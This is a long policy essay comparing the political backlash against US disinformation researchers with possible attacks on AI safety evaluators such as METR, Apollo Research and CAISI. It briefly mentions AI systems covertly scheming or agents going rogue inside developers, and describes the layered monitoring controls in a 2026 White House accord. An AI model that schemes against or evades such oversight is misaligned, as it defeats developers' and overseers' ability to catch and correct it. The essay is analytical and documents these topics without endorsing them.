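# What the political backlash against disinformation research suggests for AI safety's institutions

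## The two fields and the events compared

Disinformation research studies who makes false and misleading claims, how those claims spread and what slows them down. The field grew fast in the United States after 2016. From 2021 on, Republican politicians and conservative activists attacked it as censorship. Congressional committees demanded researchers' records, private plaintiffs sued them, and in 2025 the federal government cancelled many of their grants. AI safety is the effort to find and reduce the dangers of advanced AI systems, including the danger that people lose control of them. It came under political attack in September 2026, when senior US officials denounced effective altruism, as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most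 good, and its donors have funded much AI safety work.

Hostile critics themselves compare the two fields. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a polemic from a group that campaigns against online censorship, likens AI safety to the early "censorship industry" and names METR, one of the field's leading evaluators, as an example. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* is friendlier and agrees with that piece on little, but it makes a similar comparison. It argues that people in AI safety overlook what online platforms learned about safety before them.

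### What disinformation researchers and moderators did

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the motive of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Researchers often study the two together because outsiders can rarely observe a speaker's intent. Officials sometimes add a third term, malinformation, for true information used to mislead or harm.

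All three words are now politically loaded. Some American researchers have replaced "disinformation" with more neutral or technical terms, according to The Japan Times' *What researchers call disinformation* (2025). In a March 2026 settlement, the parties to a lawsuit over government pressure on platforms agreed that putting such a label on speech does not strip it of constitutional protection (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, *Consent Decree*).

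Trust and safety is the work inside online companies of setting and enforcing rules on harmful content and conduct. Content moderation is the part that decides whether to leave particular posts and accounts alone, label them, show them to fewer people or take them down. Facebook, for instance, began to fact-check and demote misleading claims about elections in 2016 and to remove false health claims in 2018, according to a ruling quoted by Masnick (2026) in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*. Masnick (2026), in *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*, insists that nearly all trust and safety work has nothing to do with removing content. He fiercely opposes the campaign against the field and gives no figures, but the field does include people who keep images of child abuse off the internet, and few of its critics object to that.

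Universities did much of the research. Several founded centres after Russia tried to interfere in the 2016 election, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack*. The best known, the Stanford Internet Observatory, opened in 2019 and studied child exploitation as well as false claims about elections and vaccines, according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*. Federal grants paid for part of the academic work. The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) describes one that went to a Boston University team that looked for ways to encourage social media users to check the sources of their posts.

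Nonprofits such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Global Disinformation Index published research and campaigned for stricter rules. In the federal government, an FBI task force watched for foreign influence operations, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) dealt with false claims about elections as part of its duty to protect voting systems, and a State Department office countered foreign propaganda. The companies' own teams decided what to do about posts, and only they could take one down. Much of the later quarrel was about how far the other groups had persuaded or pushed the companies to do so.

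### The backlash from 2020 to 2026

- 2020: Stanford and the University of Washington led the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition that tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to platforms.
- January 2021: Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended President Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol.
- 2022: Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had pressed platforms to censor posts.
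- December 2022: Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, opened its internal records to chosen journalists, and HIIG's *Defending Europe’s disinformation researchers* singles out their "Twitter Files" for amplifying the campaign.
- 2023: At least three congressional committees were investigating an alleged "censorship regime" and demanding researchers' records, according to TRAILS's *Disinformation Researchers Under Investigation*.
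- 2023: America First Legal, which the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller ran, brought a suit against researchers and their institutions.
- 4 July 2023: In the Missouri case, Judge Terry Doughty barred federal officials from many kinds of contact with social media companies.
- June 2024: The Supreme Court reversed that order because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, meaning an injury that the defendants caused and a court could remedy.
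- June 2024: The Stanford Internet Observatory had by now lost its top leadership, Michigan Public reported.
- 20 January 2025: On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order on "ending federal censorship".
- Early 2025: Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force.
- April 2025: The National Science Foundation announced an end to grants for disinformation research, according to Jackson and Iyer (2025), in *Fantasy Becomes Reality as Trump Takes Revenge on Disinformation Researchers*.
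- April 2025: Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed what remained of the State Department's office.
- December 2025: The State Department adopted a policy of denying visas to people who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation and related jobs.
- 23 December 2025: The department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four European campaigners, as Bahgat (2025), in *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*, reported.
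- 9 March 2026: A coalition of technology researchers sued over the visa policy, according to the case page for Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.
- 23 March 2026: The parties to the Missouri case signed a ten-year settlement, which Judge Doughty then approved, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.
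- July 2026: News came that Doughty had dismissed the suit against the researchers for lack of standing, more than three years after it began.
- 14 July 2026: A federal court in Washington suspended the visa policy while the case continued.

Until January 2025 the pressure came from congressional committees, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. Then the executive branch, which controls grants, agency staff and visas, joined them. Jackson and Iyer treat the first phase as almost a rehearsal for the second. That seems right for the agencies and the grant-holders, but Stanford's group had lost its leaders before Trump returned to office.

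### AI safety's institutions, and who pays for them

Universities matter less in AI safety than in disinformation research. Companies and well-funded nonprofits do a growing share of AI safety research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, because they have more resources and move faster. The two fields therefore differ in their funding and legal position.

Independent evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or review its safety practices. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether they might take actions no human intended. Donations fund nearly all of its work. Its donors include TED's Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR accepts no money from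 AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models, which they provide free in large amounts.

METR's output is published evidence. METR's *Why donate?* lists, among other things, a pilot report on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that develop them, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the terms of such work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

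Outside evaluators have recently gained closer access to AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The same announcement mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Disinformation researchers had nothing comparable under Trump. The accord bears the White House's name even though Trump's officials denounce the movement behind part of AI safety's funding.

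Apollo Research, a second evaluator, looks for scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In 2024 it tested an OpenAI model before public release for the first time (Apollo Research, *About Apollo*). Philanthropy helped fund its start, partly through a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated mission alongside profit. Investors now pay for its product arm, which builds tools for monitoring AI coding agents, while philanthropy still covers its governance work and some of its research. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders. Even so, critics can easily attack Apollo, unlike METR, for warning of a danger and also selling protection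 against it.

Government institutes test models with public money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its operating budget is only $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank that wants it increased. CAISI evaluates models before release under agreements with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It is less clear how much of the results the public will see. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two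 senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar testing. British taxpayers fund it, so American politicians cannot cut its budget. It also funds other organizations, and METR counts it as both a donor and a partner.

The most prominent private grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it backed Apollo. Its money comes largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major Democratic donor. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reports critics' charge that Coefficient Giving is behind a coordinated campaign of alarm about AI. Smaller funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund,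 also appear on METR's list of supporters.

Advocacy groups spend donors' money on lobbying, public campaigns and, increasingly, elections. Their main opponent is Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the committee had reported a quarter without new donations, and committees that favour AI safety had become a major force in campaign funding. The advocacy groups' work is openly political, so an evaluator that shares a donor with one of them may have trouble persuading outsiders that the two are separate.

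The safety teams inside AI developers are the nearest equivalent to trust and safety teams. They test models, build safeguards and write internal risk assessments, some of which outsiders then check. METR, for example, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Like content moderators, these teams can help restrict a product directly, and they keep their jobs only as long as the company wants the work done.

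### What one case can show about another

A single past case can show that a route of attack exists. Committees demanded researchers' communications, and the demands and lawsuits together cost universities and researchers millions of dollars in legal fees, so we know this can happen to people who study a technology. For each route, we can then ask what made it work and whether AI safety shares that condition. For example, cancelling federal grants hurts a university laboratory badly but would barely affect METR, although an attack on METR's donors might hurt it.

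Disinformation research was chosen for this comparison because politicians attacked it, so it can't show how likely such attacks are. Estimating that would require also counting the fields that did similar work in similar conditions and were left alone. Schafer and Starbird (2023) point out that election workers have faced threats and medical scientists a backlash on social media. Those examples make the pattern look less peculiar to one field, but they too were chosen because hostility occurred. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, by contrast, draws lessons from issues that mostly stayed out of party politics. It relied on language models to find and summarise the relevant research, so its advice is better treated as hypotheses. It also assumed that neither major party had a clear position on AI safety, which is harder to believe since September 2026.

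The two cases are also not independent. Claes de Vreese, a political scientist in Amsterdam, told Jackson and Iyer that the tactics used against disinformation research are easy to copy. Attackers can reuse what worked, and the people under attack can prepare for it. Both possibilities make the first case more relevant to the second, but they have opposite effects on how likely the attacks are to succeed.

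There is a deeper disagreement about whether the features of a field matter at all. Jackson and Iyer argue that the administration wanted useful enemies, and that concessions, explanations and changes of vocabulary therefore would not have helped. If they are right, AI safety can learn how an attack would proceed but not much about how to avoid one. The alternative is that certain features made disinformation research easier to attack, or made the attacks hurt more. Five are worth testing:

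- Closeness to decisions that restrict others. A researcher could not delete a post but could report it to a company that could; an evaluator cannot block a model, but its findings may lead a developer or a government to hold one back.
- Uneven effects on the parties. A rule that falls more heavily on one party's supporters gives that party a grievance, even if whoever wrote the rule had no such aim.
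- A story of a hidden network. Small fields share funders, staff and projects as a matter of course, and a hostile writer can lay out those ties as a conspiracy.
- Exposure to legal demands. This depends on who can compel an organisation to hand over its records, what those records contain, and who pays the lawyers.
- Dependence on a few sources of money and access. One donor, agency or company that withdraws can then end a whole line of work.

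The first of these may apply to a field as a whole more than to the people in it. Academics who had no part in the Election Integrity Partnership told Times Higher Education that they had come under pressure too, and The New York Times reviewed abstracts of cancelled grants, none of which called for censoring anything. AI safety researchers who have never advised anyone to delay a model may not be protected from similar treatment.

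## Reporting posts to platforms, and testing models before release

Most disinformation research was ordinary, publicly available scholarship that nobody had to act on. But reporting posts to social media companies did the most to expose the field to political backlash. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership identified posts and reported them privately to the companies that could take them down.

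### One report's path through the system

Four students came up with the idea for the Election Integrity Partnership, according to the coalition's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021). The Stanford Internet Observatory had funded them to volunteer as interns at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. At the time, no federal agency was responsible for correcting false claims about polling stations, so local election officials had no central place to turn when one spread. After consulting CISA, Stanford formed the coalition on 26 July 2020, a hundred days before the election, with the University of Washington, the analytics company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. At its busiest it had 120 analysts, many of them students. It was not a legal entity and relied on good faith between the four partners.

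The partnership confined itself to voting. Its analysts looked for wrong information about how to vote, content that might frighten people away from the polls, encouragement to vote illegally, and unsupported claims that the result was rigged. They ignored attacks on a candidate's character. Claims that cast doubt on the result made up 72% of what they handled.

Each case became a "ticket" in the kind of software help desks use to track complaints. A ticket could cover one post or hundreds of web addresses. The partnership's own people opened 79% of the tickets. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that relays reports from state and local election officials, submitted 16%. The rest came from others, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the Democratic National Committee, the NAACP and the campaign group Common Cause.

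On 13 October 2020 a civil society group submitted a ticket about a Facebook post containing a screenshot of voting advice about a mark. The group explained that the advice was wrong for some states and that people were copying it all over Facebook. A junior analyst archived the post, answered a standard set of questions about it and found identical text on other platforms. A senior analyst then tagged Facebook and Twitter so staff at both companies could open the ticket and judge the post against their own rules. A manager added the Center for Internet Security so that election officials would know the claim might reach them. The ticket then went into a monitoring queue, and an analyst closed it once the platforms had replied.

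The Election Integrity Partnership chose this case to show the value of its system. The choice is understandable, because the advice could have confused voters and everyone who might need to know about it found out quickly. But the analysts themselves described the post as well-intentioned. The process gave two large companies and a channel to election officials access to the ticket, while the post's author could not see it and had no part in the process.

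Analysts tagged a platform about a post within the partnership's scope only if the post seemed to break one of the platform's published policies. They also searched for outside fact-checks, from sources such as newspapers or election offices, and found at least one for about 42% of tickets. For the rest, either no fact-checker had looked at the claim or the claim was hard to check. For example, a photograph of discarded ballots may be genuine but still mislead people who take it as proof of mass fraud. A tag therefore meant that an analyst thought a post broke a platform's rule, but nobody had necessarily shown the post to be false.

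### What became of the 4,832 addresses

Between 3 September and 19 November 2020, the partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope and tagged an outside organisation on 363 of them. Twitter got 220, Facebook 158, Google 46 and TikTok 40. Facebook responded to 76% of its tickets and TikTok to 90%, with Twitter and Google in between. A response meant only that the company confirmed it was looking into the ticket.

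On 7 December, the Election Integrity Partnership ran a program that visited all 4,832 web addresses from those tickets, across five platforms, to see what the companies had done.

| What the program found | Share of addresses |
|---|---|
| No visible action | 65% |
| A warning label | 21% |
| Content gone | 13% |
| Content hidden behind a warning that a reader could click past | 1% |

The program could not tell whether a platform had removed a post or its author had deleted it, so the companies removed at most 13% of the addresses, or about 630. It also could not detect whether a platform had shown a post to fewer people, so the companies may have taken some action on more than 35%. Responses varied by platform and by type of claim. TikTok removed 64% of the addresses it received, and the platforms together took some action on about 45% of those that announced a victory too early.

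Even the full list is tiny compared with the 22 million tweets that critics later accused the partnership of getting censored. Platforms had their own ways of finding posts that broke their rules, and the partnership had no comparison group of similar posts that nobody reported. So neither side can tell how many of the reported posts would have been labelled or gone missing anyway. The 65% does show that companies felt free to leave a reported post alone.

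### CISA's part

CISA was involved from the start, and not only through the students' internships. The partnership's timeline records a meeting on 9 July 2020 to present the concept to the agency, more than two weeks before the launch.

During the campaign, a county official who spotted a false post could report it to an information-sharing centre run by the Center for Internet Security. The centre passed the report to the platforms, and it also went into the Election Integrity Partnership's ticket system. The partnership's analysts worked out how far the claim had spread and sent their findings back through the centre. The partnership acknowledged that a CISA task force on foreign influence helped with the reporting. In a letter to Stanford's lawyer, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) cited a specific episode from a court filing by the plaintiffs in the Missouri lawsuit. According to the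 filing, the Center for Internet Security, which CISA helped to fund, emailed the agency about one of the partnership's tickets, and CISA forwarded the email to Twitter, Facebook and YouTube.

A complaint could thus reach a company by more than one route, including through a federal agency, so it was harder to tell whom the company was responding to.

The Center for Internet Security filed 101 tickets for officials' complaints, including half of all tickets about fake official election accounts and four of the nine about phishing. One concerned a counterfeit Arizona voting site that asked people for their Social Security numbers, which hardly anyone would defend as free speech. But the centre also filed 42% of the tickets about claims that ballots were being rejected, and such claims are much closer to political argument. By December, about half the web addresses with unfounded claims of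 that kind had disappeared, a higher rate than for any other claim except incitement to violence. It isn't clear from the published figures whether the posts that disappeared were the ones officials had reported. But officials were most active on a subject where removal was unusually common, and a critic could reasonably have given that more attention.

### The same method, applied to vaccines

In 2021 the four partners joined two centres at New York University and a project of the National Conference on Citizenship to form the Virality Project, which tracked false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The title page of its final report, *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022), lists them all. The House Judiciary Committee noted that the project filed tickets in the same software as the election partnership. One of the project's weekly briefings, *Weekly Briefing #31* (2021), described the work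 as supporting information exchange between health officials, government and social media platforms, and gave an email address for public officials who wanted to join.

Claims about vaccines were harder to judge than claims about voting. A county clerk can confirm when the polls close, but much of what people posted about vaccines in 2021 was neither plainly true nor plainly false, and some of it described their own experiences. In a slide presentation, DiResta (2022), who led the Virality Project at Stanford, sorted the claims it followed into safety, efficacy, distribution and conspiracy. The safety category included the false claim that the vaccine alters a person's DNA, but also first-person videos of adverse reactions, which may be honest. The project's *Weekly Briefing #26* (2021) covered a statement by the American football player Cole Beasley about his own choice not to get vaccinated,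 and a congressman's use of a Cleveland Clinic study.

Including something in a briefing is not the same as asking for it to be taken down. Health officials have good reason to learn what people are worried about, including worries that rest on real events. But in public, the project did not always distinguish between understanding what people were saying and intervening. Stanford News' *Disinformation about the COVID-19 vaccine is a problem* described DiResta's team as working to "detect and disrupt" false claims in real time. Someone who read that and then found a footballer's personal decision in a briefing for officials and platforms could easily conclude that the team wanted to act against the footballer.

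### Who did the censoring?

The First Amendment restrains the government but leaves private companies free to moderate as they like. The critics argued that officials had evaded it by using researchers and platforms to suppress speech that the government itself may not suppress. The House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan, said it was investigating whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with companies and other intermediaries to censor lawful speech." It pointed out that government partners could create tickets and that analysis went back to election officials. It also cited the Missouri plaintiffs' claim that White House staff had coordinated with Stanford staff about vaccine information.

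Some of the committee's evidence was poor. It asserted that companies had moderated content because of the tickets, and its example was the response rate of 75% or more, which counted acknowledgements. The relevant number was the 35% on which platforms visibly acted, which appears in the same report.

The partnership's account of its own purpose helped the critics more. In *The Long Fuse*, the Election Integrity Partnership observed that the First Amendment would probably keep law enforcement away from election falsehoods that start inside the United States, and it presented the limited federal role as a gap for private organisations to fill. A hostile reader could take this as close to a confession, but there is nothing improper about a private body doing what the state may not. A newspaper, for example, can refuse a letter that no official could lawfully suppress. The arrangement becomes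 a constitutional problem if officials steer the private body or pressure the company, so the dispute is about how much they did either.

In *A Battle for Better Information*, Starbird (2023), who helped lead the University of Washington's part of the work, denied that researchers make policy or act as censors. She wrote that they told platforms about content that seemed to violate the platforms' own election rules, and that her own group mostly published threads and articles that anyone could read.

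She is right about who decided what happened to the posts. No analyst could remove one, and the companies took no action on most of those reported. The partnership's own staff also opened nearly four-fifths of the tickets, which doesn't fit the idea that officials directed the reporting.

Her account is still incomplete. It mentions state and local election officials as partners but leaves out CISA and the State Department. The researchers also did more than report violations of the platforms' existing rules. The Election Integrity Partnership said it had helped strengthen those rules, and in its final report it urged platforms to impose clear consequences on accounts that repeatedly broke them. Campaigning for stricter rules is respectable, but people who do so and then report violations have some responsibility for what follows.

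The record therefore supports a charge of close cooperation that included federal agencies, but the ticket figures do not support a charge of coercion. Separate evidence concerns jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether that pressure was lawful, because it found in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

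### When a developer commissions the test

AI evaluators also examine something other people made and report to someone who can hold it back. What happens next depends a great deal on who receives the report.

The developer usually decides whether to release a model. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, but it had no power to make Anthropic withdraw anything. A developer may decide to hold a model back itself. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model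 on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns.

In the ticket system, an analyst reported a post, a company decided what to do about it, and the user who wrote it could lose it. In an evaluation like METR's, the developer agrees to the test, decides how to respond to the result and bears most of the consequences. It may also control part of what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's later assessment. The developer therefore has little reason to complain that outsiders reported it without its knowledge, though it might argue that the evaluator was wrong, which is a healthier kind of dispute.

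The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows this pattern. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It is two pages long, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised the four layers of control it asks of companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

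1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models do not break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
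4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company deals with the problems.

So the evaluator's findings go to the board of the company being evaluated. None of the four layers gives an outsider the power to stop a release. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. He is a founding donor to Leading the Future, AI safety's main political opponent, and evidently did not see evaluation on these terms as a threat.

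Others thought the terms too weak. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much, and that Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The complaint that evaluators lend a good name to companies that do as they please is nearly the opposite of the one that hurt disinformation researchers, and evaluators might well face both.

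The two cases would become more alike if the accord's steps became law. According to the accord, it may over time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." If a law required an auditor's approval before a model's release, the auditor's opinion would have legal force, and the companies would have more reason to fight it.

### When the government does the testing

The federal government had already held back models in June, before any law required an evaluation. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Section 3 requires the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The agencies must then design a framework that lets developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as one the government should see. The government would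 have 30 days to review a model, less time than some in the industry had expected (Fortune, 2026). Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

On paper, participation is voluntary. The order's key provisions say so, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration had little choice. Compulsory permits would have required an existing statute or a new one from Congress to authorize them, and the order cites no such authority.

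Ten days later, the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). The Commerce Department used export controls to do this, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the publicly available model of the two.

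The White House next asked OpenAI to pause the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, but it agreed and limited access to a few organisations that the White House approved, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which drew on reporting by Politico. OpenAI argued against making such vetting permanent, the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported.

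The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only." The think tank leans left and opposes this White House, but the complaint is not confined to opponents. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* also described interventions in particular companies without clear rules. In mid-October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating developers may also share models with foreign governments, which Britain's AI Security Institute depends on.

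The resemblance to the disinformation case is much stronger here, and it has little to do with METR. Critics of the Election Integrity Partnership said that officials had used friendly cooperation to get what the Constitution forbade them to order. Critics of the 2026 framework can make a similar argument, that officials use "voluntary" cooperation to get what no statute allows them to order. The GPT-5.6 episode looks a lot like jawboning, except that the government was asking a company to hold back a product rather than remove posts. The Anthropic case was more direct, since the Commerce Department invoked legal powers it already had.

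CAISI is the safety institution most exposed to this, because it belongs to the department that made Anthropic withdraw its two models. That doesn't show that a CAISI test led to the withdrawal. But the government's framework is unpublished, its benchmark is classified, and a senator has raised reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings. Under those conditions, neither a company that loses a release date nor anyone else can check what part the testers played. Disinformation researchers published their methods and figures, even if their opponents then misread them.

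Independent evaluators stand further from such decisions, but perhaps not far enough to avoid being blamed for them. If METR finds a dangerous ability in a model and an official cites the finding when blocking the model's release, METR will have had about as much control over the outcome as the Stanford students who reported posts had over Twitter's response. The partnership's analysts were blamed for platforms' decisions even though they didn't have the final say.

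### Delaying a product and restricting speech

Even so, delaying a company's product is less serious than suppressing a citizen's opinion. Americans accept that a regulator may keep a medicine or an aircraft off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe. They don't accept this for political opinions, and their courts are especially hostile to schemes that require people to get permission before they speak. Anthropic had its models back within three weeks, and it had lawyers and direct contact with the government throughout. A voter has no such access, and one whose post disappears at the end of October has usually lost the chance to make the point before the election.

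This helps evaluators, but it is not a complete defence. People also use general-purpose models to write, argue and look things up, so withdrawing a model takes those uses away from customers. The legal status of models is also unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

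The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, goes further. It argues that if the White House vets models before release, the government can block a company's revenue and so demand concessions in return for approval. Those concessions might serve the public at first and later become a way to restrict what models may tell people. The institute compares this with China, where the government can veto both the AI products that citizens use and what those products say. This progression is speculative, but the argument does not depend on the current testers' motives, so people who distrust this administration or the next one can use it equally well.

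How much an evaluator should worry about this depends on what it tests. Testing whether a model can break into a bank's computers or help somebody make a pathogen has little to do with anyone's opinions. But an evaluator that scores how accurately a model answers questions about elections or vaccines, and passes those scores to an official who can delay the model's release, would be making the kind of judgements that got the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project into trouble.

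## Whether the work fell more heavily on one party

Republicans complained that platforms, and the researchers who advised them, punished conservatives more than liberals. They were largely right about the numbers. Twitter suspended far more Trump supporters than Biden supporters after the 2020 election, and users of X, as Twitter is now called, still correct more Republican posts than Democratic ones. The dispute is about the cause, because moderators can apply the same rule to everyone and still penalize mostly one side.

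### One threshold and two groups

Suppose a platform suspends anyone who posts five or more false claims in a month. It has two groups of 1,000 users. Members of one group average two false claims a month, and members of the other average four. If the claims scatter at random around those averages (a Poisson distribution, in statistical terms), the numbers come out like this:

| Average false claims per user | Suspensions if the limit is five | Suspensions if the limit is eight |
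|---|---|---|
| Two | 53 | 1 |
| Four | 371 | 51 |

With a limit of five, the group that posts twice as many false claims has seven times as many accounts suspended, because the rule catches only the heaviest posters. A more lenient rule increases the ratio. With a limit of eight, the platform suspends fewer people overall, but nearly fifty times as many from that group as from the other.

Now suppose the moderators are biased. Both groups average four false claims, but the moderators suspend members of one group at eight false claims and members of the other at five. They suspend 51 people from the first group and 371 from the second, almost exactly the totals that the fair rule produced when the groups behaved differently. So we can't tell from the totals whether the moderators were biased. To find out, someone has to measure what each group posted without relying on the people accused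 of bias.

### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four colleagues studied Twitter suspensions in a paper for *Nature*, which Mosleh (2024) summarised in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded the news sites each person had linked to in the month before the election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

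To judge the quality of the links, the researchers chose 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories, and had eight professional fact-checkers rate them. Conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, so the team also collected ratings from 970 ordinary people, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The team also ran the comparison with the Republicans' ratings alone. The balanced panel gave fairly high marks to the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* as well as to *The New York Times*, and its lowest marks to sites such as Before It's News.

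By the balanced panel's ratings, the median Trump supporter in the sample had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. The Trump group also shared far more such links when only Republicans rated the sites, which is good evidence against the charge that liberal raters produced the result.

That answer only covers websites, though. A Republican who thinks Before It's News is untrustworthy has not agreed that Twitter should remove any particular claim about postal ballots. The researchers also didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account. They claim only that unequal suspensions are not enough to prove bias, not that they ruled it out. David Rand, a co-author, said he would make the same point if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

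The timing probably mattered too. Reason, a libertarian magazine, says it is unsurprising that Trump's supporters shared more claims about a stolen election in 2020, and suspects that Democrats shared more dubious excuses after Hillary Clinton lost in 2016. The Election Integrity Partnership dealt mostly with claims that cast doubt on the result, and a rule against such claims will apply mostly to supporters of whoever lost.

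But one candidate's refusal to accept defeat can't explain the whole pattern. Mosleh and his colleagues found similar associations in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* shows that conservative users shared lower-quality news on each of seven platforms in January 2024. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the share for Democratic politicians stayed below 1%. Some politicians can respond to moderation by issuing subpoenas, whereas ordinary users who lose an account can only complain.

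The imbalance also varied with events. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the Capitol riot, found no major partisan tilt in the posts that disappeared before 6 January 2021. The partisan balance of removed posts changed around the riot, though it hardly changed among posts that stayed up.

Vaccines are a clearer case of a neutral rule that had a partisan effect. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collects scholars' answers to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how platforms restrict users. One of those scholars, David Broniatowski of George Washington University, had found that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. The published rules didn't mention politics. But in the years before the pandemic, vaccine sceptics had increasingly presented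 refusal as a civil right, which fitted well with conservatism, so a rule about health fell mainly on the right. Facebook apparently removed some pro-vaccine material too, and Broniatowski attributes the whole pattern to flawed enforcement rather than political bias.

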